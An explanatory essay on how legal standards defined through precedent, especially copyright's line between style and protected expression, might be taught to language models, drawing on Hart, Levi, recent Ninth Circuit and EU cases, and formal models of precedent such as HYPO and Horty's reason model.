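# Teaching AI Models Standards That Law Defines Only Through Precedent

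## Rules, standards and precedent in law

Legal norms differ in how much of their content exists before a dispute begins. A speed limit is complete on the day it takes effect. Other norms get their content from court decisions, one dispute at a time, and no document states them in a form that a person could apply directly. For example, copyright law lets anyone imitate an artist's style but reserves protected expression to the artist, and only decided cases show roughly where one ends and the other begins. Negligence law's requirement of reasonable care also gets its content from decided cases.

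Ordinary use of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can involve norms that law defines only through precedent, for instance when someone asks for a story in a living novelist's style. Developers have two obvious ways to teach a model such a norm. They can write it down as well as they can, or they can show the model the cases. Lawyers were debating the same choice long before language models existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

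### Rules and standards

A rule is a norm whose content lawmakers fix before the facts arise. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a 65-mile-an-hour speed limit, where the triggering fact of driving faster than 65 leads to a determinate legal result. A standard is a norm whose content someone works out when applying it. For example, if the law requires drivers to use reasonable care, a judge or jury decides afterwards whether driving at 50 miles an hour was careful given the road and the fog.

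Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set, and treats how detailed a law is as a separate question. A tax code with four hundred exceptions is therefore still a body of rules.

Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, uses the old advice to stop, look and listen where there is traffic to explain why lawmakers should not turn every standard into a rule. Following the advice usually does no harm, but the delay could be fatal if the car is carrying a man who is bleeding to death, and in some situations looking would not avert the danger anyway. Negligence law aims at precautions that prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much else, and nobody can list in advance the circumstances in which those aims will conflict. Killing is easier to regulate by rule, because so few circumstances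 outweigh it that legislators can forbid it and name the exceptions, such as self-defence. Which side of the road to drive on is even easier to settle by rule, since it hardly matters which side the law prescribes as long as everyone keeps to it.

Because a standard is flexible, the people it governs may learn what it required of them only when a court finds that they have broken it.

### Open texture

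The contrast is less firm than it looks, because rules are made of words. Hart imagined two fathers going into church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat. The other takes off his own hat and tells his son to watch. The boy who sees only the demonstration has to guess many things, such as whether he could use his left hand, whether speed matters, and whether he may put the hat back on inside. The boy who hears the rule seems able to apply it by himself.

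Sooner or later, a person following a general rule meets a case that its words don't clearly settle. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a motor-car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this feature of general language open texture. General words have a core of clear instances, surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful ones.

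Better drafting shrinks the margin but doesn't remove it, because guidelines for interpreting a rule also consist of general words that need interpreting. Hart saw two human handicaps behind this problem of language. Lawmakers do not know every combination of facts that the future will bring. And because they never thought of the toy car, they never decided how much peace in the park they would give up for the children who enjoy it. Whoever applies the rule has to make that choice when the toy car turns up. Hart thought this person does much what the boy with the demonstration does, taking the plain case, the motor-car, as an example and asking whether the new thing resembles it closely enough in the respects that matter. If Hart was right, rules that a developer writes for a model will still require comparison between cases at the margin.

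Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, doubted that the ordinary meaning of a rule's words settles even the core cases. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could say whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for.

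Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts that Hart aimed his example of a rule against vehicles in the park at the legal realists, who stressed how little legal rules determine. In Hart's view, they had mistaken hard appellate cases for the whole of law. Disputes with an obvious winner seldom reach a judge, so reported decisions over-represent hard cases. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, conceded this, and compared the place of litigated cases among disputes with that of homicidal mania in normal life. A model trained on law reports will therefore see many borderline cases, such as a toy car in the park, and very few clear ones, such as a bus.

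### What a court does with an earlier decision

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a precedent is an earlier decision that later courts must either follow or give reasons for not following. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, most judgments do not become precedents because the parties dispute only the facts, and a case creates a precedent only when they dispute the law itself.

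The binding part of a precedent is its holding, or *ratio decidendi*: the court's ruling on the disputed point of law, tied to the facts that the court treated as decisive. Everything else in the judgment is dicta, which later courts may disregard. Judges rarely label their holdings, so later readers have to construct them from the judgment, and deciding how general to make them is often hard. In one British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though they had no contract. That holding could be read to cover only ginger beer, all drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure if made carelessly. The reasoning in a judgment tends to favour one level of generality, but sometimes it leaves the choice open.

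The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a clear holding from the law of trusts, in which a trustee looks after property for somebody else's benefit. A trustee wrongly gives the property to someone who pays nothing for it and doesn't suspect any wrongdoing, and the court orders the recipient to give it back. If another recipient later comes to court in the same position, the judge follows the precedent and orders the same, even if the judge thinks the first decision was a mistake.

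A later recipient also paid nothing, but has relied on the gift and pledged the property as security for a loan. The court may distinguish the precedent, declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters, and let this recipient keep the property. Its narrower ruling must retain the facts on which the earlier holding rested, and the first recipient must still lose under it. The court therefore cannot distinguish the cases by the new recipient's good faith, since the first recipient also acted in good faith.

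Overruling is more drastic than distinguishing, because the court declares that an earlier decision no longer states the law. Only some courts may overrule, and they must at least regard the earlier decision as wrong, generally as plainly wrong. Any court may distinguish, so the English Court of Appeal can distinguish decisions of the court above it even though it cannot overrule them. Common lawyers see overruling as a change in the law, normally for past events as well as future ones, but they treat a new distinction as a limit that the precedent always had. Theorists disagree about exactly what constrains judges when they overrule or distinguish, and some have built formal models of those constraints.

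### Levi's moving categories

Over decades, such steps can change the category that the judges believe they are applying. *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), the classic account by Chicago law professor Edward Levi, describes legal reasoning as reasoning by example. A judge notices a likeness between two cases, states the rule implicit in the earlier one, and applies it to the later one. Each application adds a member to the class with which the next judge compares a new case, so the rule changes as judges use it.

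Levi's best-known illustration concerns manufacturers. In 1842 an English court refused to let an injured coachman sue the man responsible for keeping the coach in repair, because the two had no contract with each other. Judges made an exception for things dangerous in themselves, such as a loaded gun. In 1852 New York's highest court put a mislabelled poison into that class. Over the next decades judges excluded a circular saw's balance wheel and a steam boiler but included a ninety-foot scaffold and, later, a coffee urn. By then the class contained things that nobody would call dangerous if they were properly made. In 1916 the same New York court heard the case of Donald MacPherson, whose Buick had collapsed because of a defective wheel. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the class included anything reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if negligently made, which all but ended the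 old requirement of a contract.

In 1900, the phrase "inherently dangerous" alone would have been a poor guide to how MacPherson would be decided. The list of earlier decisions was a better guide, but it did not settle whether a car belonged on it, and the chief judge dissented. MacPherson was a contested case, meaning one that existing decisions do not settle or on which competent deciders who know the law disagree.

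### How a language model acquires a norm

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a computer sets these numbers by working through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting them so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. After enough adjustments, the model continues "Once upon a" with "time", an example from *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025).

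*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the text used to train AI models includes large collections of case law, legislation and legal treatises. A model has therefore processed many discussions of reasonable care before anyone sets out to teach it the standard, and some of those discussions will have been wrong about the law.

Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers further, with less data and a narrower purpose. Commonly, the model produces answers, people or another model grade them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The graders usually work from a specification, which is any material that sets out how a model should behave. Today this is typically a list of written principles from the developer, but it could equally consist of examples or decided cases.

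In prompting, a user or developer adds instructions, a written rule or a dozen decided cases to the text that the model processes before it answers. The added text changes the probabilities of the model's outputs in that conversation only and leaves its parameters unchanged. Kolt and colleagues report that some systems also retrieve their specification and reason about it before they respond.

Caputo compares this process to adjudication. Training data serves as precedent, and the output is a kind of holding because it condenses past patterns into one answer. When precedent supports several answers, a judge turns to justice or policy. Similarly, developers use fine-tuning to favour values such as helpfulness and fairness. The comparison is good up to a point, but it leaves out authority. A lower court must follow a higher one even when it disagrees. The pretraining objective does not distinguish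 majority opinions from dissents, or precedents in force from overruled ones. Unless someone later teaches the model these differences in authority, it can learn them only from the surrounding text.

Whichever route a developer takes, the aim is for the model to answer correctly in cases that were in neither its training data nor its prompt. Right answers on familiar cases are weak evidence of this ability, because a model may reproduce the outcome of a famous decision from the many texts that discuss it. A model can also learn the wrong feature, like the boy outside the church, who can copy his father perfectly and still think the left hand matters instead of the bare head. Nobody will discover the mistake until a situation arises in which one occurs without the other.

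### Three meanings of "learning the standard"

A model that has "learned" a standard might (a) predict what courts will do, (b) give the answer that the precedents best support, or (c) act acceptably in borderline cases while doing some other job. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Hart used a game to distinguish predicting a decision from applying a rule. Players who keep their own score are applying the scoring rule. If they appoint an official scorer whose word is final, they still apply the rule whenever they state the score, and so does a scorer who does his duty. If the scorer is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, players who say there was no run are applying the rule correctly, not making a bad prediction, even though the scorer's decision stands. Their statements would be mere predictions only in a different game, which Hart called "scorer's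 discretion", where the scorer's choice is itself the rule. Similarly, a model could predict judgments fairly well from the judge's identity or the parties' resources without having learned the legal standard at all.

A model that answers from the precedents has to work out what the earlier decisions support, whether or not the next court will agree. A careful dissent can do this excellently and still be useless as a forecast. In a contested case, however, it can be unclear which outcome the precedents best support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which the law is the set of principles that best fit and justify past results taken together. This gives a model something to aim at even when past cases don't seem to settle the question. The same entry allows that some disputes may be legally indeterminate, so that a court could decide them in more than one way without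 being wrong. Hart wrote that where the law's texture is open, private individuals can only predict what the courts will decide. If so, a test that marks a model down for siding with the eventual loser of a contested case measures how well it predicts courts.

A model often has to act acceptably when nobody has asked a legal question. If it writes an advertisement, it has to avoid fraudulent claims whether or not the word "fraud" appears in its instructions. Kolt and colleagues observe that existing evaluations mostly measure how well models perform legal tasks, and seldom measure whether they comply with the law while doing other work. A model could do well on a bar exam and still write a fraudulent advertisement. A model might also act acceptably without being able to say where a court would draw the line. Asked for something close to a living artist's work, it might avoid closely copying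 the protected expression, or ask what the user wants it for. But a model that refuses every request for a recognisable style is too cautious, because it refuses work that the law allows.

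## Where copyright law draws the line between style and expression

The US Copyright Act does not mention style. Under 17 U.S.C. 102(b), copyright does not protect any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form it takes in a work. Authors own only their original expression of such things, a rule lawyers call the idea-expression distinction. Style can fall on either side of it. Describing a fight in short, flat sentences is something like a method, which any novelist may use, while a particular paragraph of Hemingway's is expression. A language model asked for a story like Hemingway's could produce text anywhere between the two.

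Authors don't own facts either. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from another company's telephone directory, because an alphabetical list of subscribers contained nothing original. Stock elements, such as the saloon in a Western, are also free for anyone to use.

Someone who sues for infringement has to prove that the defendant copied protected expression. A defendant who admits to working from the plaintiff's book can still win if they took only ideas, facts and conventions. When the copying is not word for word, US courts look for substantial similarity, which means that the later work contains too much protected expression taken from the earlier one.

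### Hand's series of abstractions

Judge Learned Hand explained the difficulty of drawing this line in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Anne Nichols had written *Abie's Irish Rose*, a hit play in which a Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman and their fathers feud until the birth of grandchildren reconciles them. Universal then released *The Cohens and the Kellys*, a film in which the children of a Jewish family and an Irish family also marry secretly, and their fathers feud and then reconcile.

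Hand ruled for Universal. The fathers in the play object to each other's religion, but religion hardly matters in the film. The film's families are neighbours who were feuding long before the marriage, and its plot centres on a fortune that the Jewish father inherits and then learns rightfully belongs to the Irish father. The two works shared a quarrel, a marriage, a grandchild, a reconciliation and some stock comic characters, and Nichols could not own those.

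Hand imagined a series of descriptions of a play, each leaving out more of what happens. The series might begin with the full script, continue with a scene-by-scene outline and a one-paragraph summary, and end with a bare statement of the theme. In Hand's words, "a great number of patterns of increasing generality will fit equally well". Protection has to stop somewhere in the series, because otherwise the playwright would own ideas, but nothing in the series marks where. "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can," Hand wrote. Judges still rely on the passage. On January 2, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, quoted from it in two opinions, *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp*, about a film, and *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, about a tattoo.

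Legislators could set the boundary as a number, as they do with speed limits, but any number would permit some obvious thefts and forbid a good deal of ordinary writing. If the law let a later play share up to five incidents with an earlier one, a playwright could copy five strange incidents that might be the earlier author's whole invention, but could not share six that turn up in every romantic comedy and belong to nobody.

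### Filtering before comparing

Later judges mostly kept the existing boundary and worked on the order in which to ask questions. The best-known procedure comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 decision by the federal appeals court in New York. A programmer who moved from Computer Associates to Altai took the source code of ADAPTER, a component that let one program run on several IBM operating systems. He used that code for about 30 percent of a similar component he wrote at Altai. When Altai's managers found out, they assigned programmers who had never seen ADAPTER to rewrite the copied parts. Altai accepted liability for the original version, so the appeal was about whether the rewritten version still copied ADAPTER's structure.

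The judges prescribed three steps, called abstraction, filtration and comparison. In abstraction, the court takes the program apart level by level, from lines of code up to its overall purpose, much as Hand did with a play. In filtration, it removes whatever copyright does not cover at each level, including ideas, choices dictated by efficiency, hardware or compatibility, and material already in the public domain. In comparison, it asks whether the defendant copied a substantial part of what is left. Very little was left in Altai's case, because the services that both components offered followed largely from what the operating systems and other programs required, and the organisation charts were simple and obvious. Altai therefore won on the rewritten version.

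A person could follow these steps in order and still not know the answer. Someone has to choose the levels, know enough about mainframe software to tell a free design choice from a forced one, and decide how much copying of the remainder is substantial. The judges conceded that the scope of protection for program structure was unclear and trusted future cases to define it better.

### The Ninth Circuit's two tests

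The Ninth Circuit, which hears Hollywood's appeals, divides substantial similarity into an extrinsic test and an intrinsic test, and a plaintiff must pass both.

The extrinsic test is objective. For books and films, the Ninth Circuit filters out unprotected elements, then compares plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events. A judge can apply this test before trial and end the case if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff, a step called summary judgment. Jurors apply the intrinsic test, deciding without help from experts whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel".

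As Judge Eric Miller explained in *Yonay*, a plot is a combination of events, and no author owns a single event. A judge who filtered out every unprotectable event would have no plot left to compare. Authors can therefore own the way they select and arrange material that is free to everyone, provided the pattern is original and has enough elements. Photographers depend heavily on this principle, since nobody owns a face or a pose in isolation. In the Ninth Circuit's *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), a photographer lost because the selection and arrangement in the two sets of photographs were not similar enough.

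How close a copy must be to infringe also depends on the work. There are few ways to paint a red bouncy ball on a blank canvas, so only a virtually identical painting would infringe. There are many more ways to write a magazine article, so copyright protects it more broadly.

### A view of Manhattan and a school for pilots

In 1976 the *New Yorker* ran a Saul Steinberg cover showing the world as seen from Ninth Avenue, with a few Manhattan blocks in detail and everything beyond the Hudson shrunk to almost nothing. Columbia Pictures advertised its 1984 film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster showing the view east across the Atlantic to Moscow. Steinberg sued, and in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) Judge Louis Stanton of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled for him on summary judgment.

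Stanton accepted that anyone may draw the world from the viewpoint of a self-absorbed New Yorker. But he saw a striking stylistic relationship between the two pictures, and he gave it weight because "style is one ingredient of 'expression'". He also identified more specific similarities. Both artists used a sketchy, whimsical line, spiky childlike lettering, a band of blue wash across the top and a strip of red along the horizon. Ornaments and façades from Steinberg's buildings reappeared in the poster, sometimes in different places. The poster's artist also admitted using the cover as a reference.

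Judge Stanton did not have to decide whether copying the drawing style alone would have been infringement. A poster of Chicago in Steinberg's style that copied none of his buildings or lettering would have been much harder to challenge.

The plaintiffs in *Yonay* also relied on the way a work was written, and they lost. In 1983 Ehud Yonay published "Top Guns", a magazine article about the US Navy's school for fighter pilots. Paramount bought the rights and made *Top Gun*. After Yonay's death his heirs took the rights back, and in 2022 Paramount released the sequel, *Top Gun: Maverick*, without paying or crediting them. The heirs described the article as New Journalism, factual reporting written as vividly as fiction.

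Miller agreed that the article was full of protected expression but found none of it in the film, writing that "what is protected is not similar, and what is similar is not protected". Yonay had written that an F-14's wings could open "like an eagle's". The film's heroes escape in an F-14 whose moving wings allow a short take-off, but nobody mentions eagles, and real F-14s have such wings. The only dialogue the two works share is "fight's on", which real pilots say before training exercises.

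The heirs also argued that the two works were similar in style in the ordinary sense. They said that characters in both talk in a droll, idiomatic, technical and unguarded way, and that both works alternate lyrical, violent flying with quiet scenes on the ground. Miller assumed both descriptions were accurate, but he held that such a way of talking was too general to protect and pointed out that pilots in training do spend part of their time on the ground. The trial judge excluded the report of the heirs' expert, a screenwriter who had made no real attempt to separate protected from unprotected material. The report observed that both works show a hero overcoming his limitations. Miller rejected the idea that an author could own that theme, noting that Homer had used it.

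Steinberg could point to ornaments on particular buildings, but Yonay's heirs had to use words loose enough to cover both the article and the film, and those words would also fit many other stories about fighter pilots. A person or model comparing two works can move up Hand's series, describing both more and more generally, until the descriptions match. This is one reason software that scores overall similarity does not measure infringement. The comparison also depends on facts found in neither work. Paramount, for example, hired a former instructor from the school to say which parts of the article were true.

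### The Miles Davis tattoo

Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the trumpeter Miles Davis against a black background in 1989, with Davis's fingers at his lips in a "Shh!" gesture. Sedlik chose the lighting and the clothes, adjusted Davis's hair, and arranged his fingers to represent a series of musical notes. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known on television as Kat Von D, offered a friend a free tattoo of Davis, and the friend sent her assistant Sedlik's photograph.

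According to the Ninth Circuit, Von Drachenberg traced the photograph, made a stencil and applied it to her friend's arm. She then did nearly all the shading freehand, with the photograph hanging beside her. Her shop advertised the tattoo as "100% exactly the same as the reference". Sedlik, who sold licences for the photograph, sued.

The case went to trial in January 2024, and the jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm. Von Drachenberg testified that she had added shading and highlights to the face and changed the hair to give a sense of movement. She had also left out the black background, the clothing and part of a wrist. The jury found that the tattoo, a preparatory sketch and four social media posts were not substantially similar to the photograph. Four more posts showed the photograph behind her as she worked. Von Drachenberg conceded that these were substantially similar, but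 the jury found that they were fair use, which permits some copying of protected expression.

On January 2, 2026, three appeal judges affirmed the jury's verdict against Sedlik without deciding whether the tattoo had taken protected expression. The verdict implied that his claim failed the intrinsic test, and the judges would not second-guess a jury's subjective impression. Because Sedlik needed to pass both tests, failing that one defeated his claim.

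Two of the three judges, Kim Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, wrote separately to attack the test they had just applied, and each joined the other's opinion. Both thought the tattoo infringed.

Wardlaw objected that jurors are told to compare the "total concept" of two works, although Section 102(b) excludes concepts from protection. A work's feel may also come from elements that nobody owns. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court separated the original parts of a telephone directory from the unoriginal ones and never asked how the whole would strike an ordinary reader. Wardlaw also worried about comparing works in different media, because a tattoo may almost never feel like a photograph to an untrained observer, however closely the artist copied the photograph. She proposed keeping the step that filters out unprotected elements and dropping the comparison of overall feel.

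Johnstone showed how courts' use of the phrase "total concept and feel" had changed. It came from a 1970 dispute over greeting cards, in which the court found that many of the shared elements, such as common phrases, were unprotected in isolation. But the combination of words, artwork and arrangement was original, and the defendant's cards matched its "total concept and feel". In 1977 the court made the phrase part of its new intrinsic test, in a case about whether McDonald's character Mayor McCheese copied a children's television show called *H.R. Pufnstuf*. At that time judges used the extrinsic test to compare ideas, and juries used the intrinsic test to compare expression. Through the 1980s judges kept adding items, such as theme and mood, to the extrinsic list. By 1990 the list covered every objective feature of expression, and the court described the intrinsic test as "virtually devoid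 of analysis". Levi would have recognised this pattern, in which courts keep the same words but change how they apply them.

Johnstone argued that the result favours defendants. A defendant who loses at trial can appeal under the extrinsic test, and the court has reversed infringement verdicts that way. A plaintiff who loses under the intrinsic test has no comparable way to appeal, and the court has never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under that test.

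The greeting cards are still a good reason to compare whole works, because a judge who examined each phrase and drawing separately would have missed what the card-maker had created. But courts can now consider combinations under the extrinsic test, through selection and arrangement, so abolishing the intrinsic test would not by itself leave combinations unprotected. The main loss would be the ordinary audience's reaction. Whether that loss matters depends on whether copyright exists to stop the taking of creative work, as Wardlaw plainly believed, or only the taking that an audience would notice.

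On June 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the panel's opinion in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) and ordered the case reheard en banc, normally before eleven judges. Sedlik's lawyers, in Glaser Weil's *Ninth Circuit Accepts En Banc Review in Sedlik Copyright Case*, called it the first copyright case in seven years that the court had agreed to rehear en banc. Experts who spoke to Robertson (2026) for *US Ninth Circuit en banc review could reshape copyright intrinsic test* thought the judges might modify or abandon the intrinsic test.

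The IP Policy Institute's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026) also lists a brief from a group of copyright scholars supporting Von Drachenberg. Zahr Said and Bruce Boyden, whose criticism of "total concept and feel" Johnstone had quoted at length, filed a brief supporting neither side. At the hearing in late September, Sedlik's counsel urged the judges to end the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. No ruling had appeared by early December, so the line between style and expression is unsettled in the circuit that includes Hollywood. The court may soon end the test, and a model trained on older opinions would then have learned an outdated one.

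Sedlik lost because judges deferred to a jury. Yonay's heirs have nearly the opposite complaint, because judges ended their case under the extrinsic test before it reached a jury. In the *Yonay Petition* (2026), they asked the US Supreme Court to step in, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's approach burdens the constitutional right to a jury trial and gives infringers an unfair advantage.

### Style in the output of AI models

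In *Digital Replicas* (2024), the US Copyright Office advised Congress not to protect artistic style under a proposed law against unauthorised imitations of people's voices and appearances. It noted that existing law may already help artists when an AI model, asked for something in an artist's style, reproduces protected elements of a particular work.

The US Copyright Office's *Generative AI Training* (2025, pre-publication version) maintains that copyright does not protect style as such, but it considers style relevant to fair use. Developers who train models on copyrighted books usually claim this defence, and one factor in it is harm to the market for the originals. The Office argued that a large volume of stylistically similar output could harm an author's market even if no single output infringed.

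In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether copyright law should protect authors from competing books written with AI models trained on their work. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing books. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, thought the argument could often succeed but found that the authors in his case had offered no meaningful evidence for it. Neither judge was deciding whether a particular output was too similar to a particular book.

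In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein did consider that question at an early stage of a New York case against OpenAI. He compared George R. R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* with ChatGPT's summary of it, and held that a reasonable jury could find them substantially similar because the summary reproduced so much of the plot and characters. The summary did not need to sound like Martin. Martin's plot was also invented, unlike the events in Yonay's article, so a judge had much less to filter out. Stein let the claim proceed without deciding whether OpenAI had infringed or had a fair use defence.

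### The European test

On December 4, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, rejected something close to "total concept and feel". The ruling, known as *Mio/konektra*, decided two furniture disputes together. In one, the Swedish furniture maker Asplund had accused another Swedish company, Mio, of infringing copyright in its "Palais Royal" dining tables (European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, *CJEU confirms that utilitarian objects are subject to the same originality requirements*, 2025).

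To get protection, a work has to reflect its author's free and creative choices. codozasady.pl's *New rules of the game in copyright protection for designs* adds that the choices the designer actually made must bear the imprint of the author's personality, and that having many shapes and colours available is not enough. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a court then decides infringement by asking whether the later object reproduces creative elements of the protected work "in a recognisable manner". Neither a shared overall visual impression nor the earlier work's degree of originality is relevant.

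Both exclusions differ from the Ninth Circuit's approach. A European court could not have rejected Sedlik's claim merely because the tattoo had a different feel from the photograph. It would have had to ask whether the arranged fingers, the lighting and the other creative choices were recognisable on the friend's arm, and by Von Drachenberg's own account those features were very similar. EU law also appears to have no equivalent of the rule for red bouncy balls, under which a work with few creative choices is protected only against near-identical copies.

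The ruling gives little support to a claim based on style alone. Following the same trend or artistic movement does not infringe copyright unless the defendant has taken specific original elements, according to *CJEU judgment in Mio & Konektra about copyright protection*, a commentary on the case. The law firm D Young & Co notes that a later work that draws on creative elements without reproducing them can itself qualify for copyright. On that reading, a European court could still have ruled for Steinberg over the lettering and the buildings, but not over a shared whimsical look.

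Some features of a style may nevertheless be creative choices in a particular work, such as an unusual way of drawing a window. The more of these features a later artist combines, the harder it is to distinguish borrowing the style from reproducing the work. The word "recognisable" does not specify how much of an element must reappear, or how far an artist may alter it before it is no longer recognisable. National courts will have to decide that, beginning with the Swedish and German courts that referred the disputes.

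## How a past decision binds a new case, and how well models follow the steps

Judge Miller compared *Top Gun: Maverick* with a magazine article, and he also had to compare the heirs' dispute with earlier disputes. Testing whether a language model can compare disputes requires an account of precedent exact enough for a computer to apply. Researchers have been writing such accounts since the 1980s, mostly about trade secrets, valuable information that a business keeps confidential.

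### HYPO and CATO

Kevin Ashley's program HYPO and its successor CATO, which Vincent Aleven designed for teaching legal argument, describe a trade-secret dispute by its factors, recurring fact patterns that each favour one side. CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if it adopted security measures, and weaker if it told outsiders the secret or if competitors could learn it by reverse-engineering the product. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) reduces the precedent *Yokana* to an outcome, a loss for the plaintiff, and three factors: a former employee had brought the plaintiff's development materials to the defendant, but the plaintiff had disclosed secrets to outsiders and competitors could have reverse-engineered the product.

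HYPO builds arguments from such cases in three steps. Suppose a company sues over another product that competitors could reverse-engineer. The defendant cites *Yokana*, which shares that factor. The company distinguishes *Yokana* by pointing out that it never told outsiders anything, or it cites a different precedent that a plaintiff won. The defendant then answers, perhaps by distinguishing the company's precedent.

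CATO added a hierarchy above the factors, which lets the program argue about how much a difference between cases matters. Suppose an earlier plaintiff lost after disclosing its secret in a public forum. A new plaintiff made no public disclosure but told the defendant its secret during negotiations. In the hierarchy, both facts bear on whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, so the defendant can downplay the difference by substituting one for the other. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), CATO lets one factor replace or cancel another only if they have a common ancestor in the hierarchy. The person who designs the hierarchy therefore decides in advance which differences a lawyer can downplay this way.

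### The result model and the reason model

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides, but they don't define when precedent leaves a court no choice. The philosopher John Horty formalised two models of this constraint, and *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) describes both.

The result model uses only the facts and outcome of the precedent. A new case must go the same way if it is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that it has every factor that favoured that side in the precedent and no factor for the other side that the precedent lacked.

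The reason model also uses the court's stated reason, which may mention only some of the winner's factors. The court's decision ranks that reason, and any larger set of factors containing it, above all the loser's factors, taken together or separately. Each later decision ranks reasons in the same way, and the later court must not reverse an earlier court's ranking of any two reasons.

Suppose that only six factors mattered in a copyright dispute over two pictures. Three favour the copyright owner: the defendant's picture has the same composition (p1), the same character details (p2), and the same pose (p3). Three favour the defendant: the shared material is a genre convention (d1), the pictures differ in many details (d2), and any remaining likeness is only in palette or brushwork (d3). Each factor is either present or absent, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible cases.

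Courts have already decided two cases. In precedent A, the facts were {p1, p2, d1}, and the owner won because of the composition, p1. In precedent B, the facts were {p3, d2, d3}, and the copier won because of the many differences, d2.

Under the result model, precedent A controls every case that has p1 and p2 but lacks d2 and d3. The other two factors can be present or absent, because p3 could only help the owner and the owner won A despite d1. A therefore controls four cases. Precedent B controls the four cases that have d2 and d3 but lack p1 and p2. Together, the precedents determine the outcome of 8 of the 64 cases and leave 56 open.

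Under the reason model, precedent A ranks p1 above d1, so the owner must win whenever p1 is present and the copier has no factor other than d1. Since p2, p3 and d1 can each be present or absent, this decides eight cases. Precedent B ranks d2 above p3, so the copier must win whenever d2 is present and the owner has no factor other than p3, which decides another eight. Together, the precedents force 16 outcomes and leave 48 open.

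| Facts of the new case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| {p1, p2, p3, d1} | owner | owner |
| {p1, d1} | open | owner |
| {p3, d2} | open | copier |
| {p1, p2, d1, d2} | open | open |
| {p2, p3} | open | open |

The models give different results for {p1, d1}, where the defendant copied the composition but not the character details. Under the result model, the court can decide either way because the owner's claim is weaker than in precedent A. Under the reason model, it must find for the owner because the earlier court treated copying the composition as enough to decide the case.

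Some open cases are easy. In {p2, p3}, no factor favors the copier and any sensible judge would find for the owner, but neither precedent requires that result. Six of the 48 open cases are one-sided in this way. A version of the reason model that required every decision to cite at least one factor would settle them too.

### What a court can do with an open case

Suppose the next dispute has the facts {p1, p2, d1, d2}. Precedent A ranked p1 above d1, so the court can't find for the copier on the basis of d1 alone. But it can distinguish precedent A and find for the copier because of d2, which was absent there. In the trust example, the later recipient likewise kept the property because of a fact that the earlier case lacked.

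That decision would rank d2 above p1 and p2 together, and the three precedents would then force 28 of the 64 outcomes. If the court instead found for the owner because of p1, the precedents would force 24. Nothing in precedents A and B favours either choice, but the court's choice would bind later courts. Levi's judges made a similar choice when they added scaffolds and coffee urns to the list of dangerous things.

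The models also start from factors that someone has already identified. In *Sedlik*, Von Drachenberg's testimony about freehand shading and altered hair was in effect an argument that d2 was present, and the jury could not have used a ranking of reasons to decide whether she was right. A yes-or-no factor also leaves out matters of degree, such as how many differences count as "many". Theorists have extended the reason model to values that come in degrees, but someone still has to measure them.

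### Rereading and contradicting precedents

Courts sometimes escape a precedent by changing their account of its reason. Mullins imagines an airline that stops a passenger from boarding with a leashed dog. The court rules for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal. The next passenger's assistance dog is not on a leash. Under the reason model, the court must find for this passenger too, unless a new factor favors the airline. But a court that wants to find for the airline might say that the earlier decision depended on the dog being both an assistance animal and on a leash.

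The court could instead treat the absence of a leash as a new factor favoring the airline and distinguish the precedent in the ordinary way. This works for the leash, but the absence of a factor that favors one side doesn't always favor the other. In a trade-secret case, for example, bribing the plaintiff's employee counts against the defendant, but not bribing anyone doesn't count in the defendant's favor. The court may also not know whether the dog was leashed, and a missing record doesn't show that it was loose.

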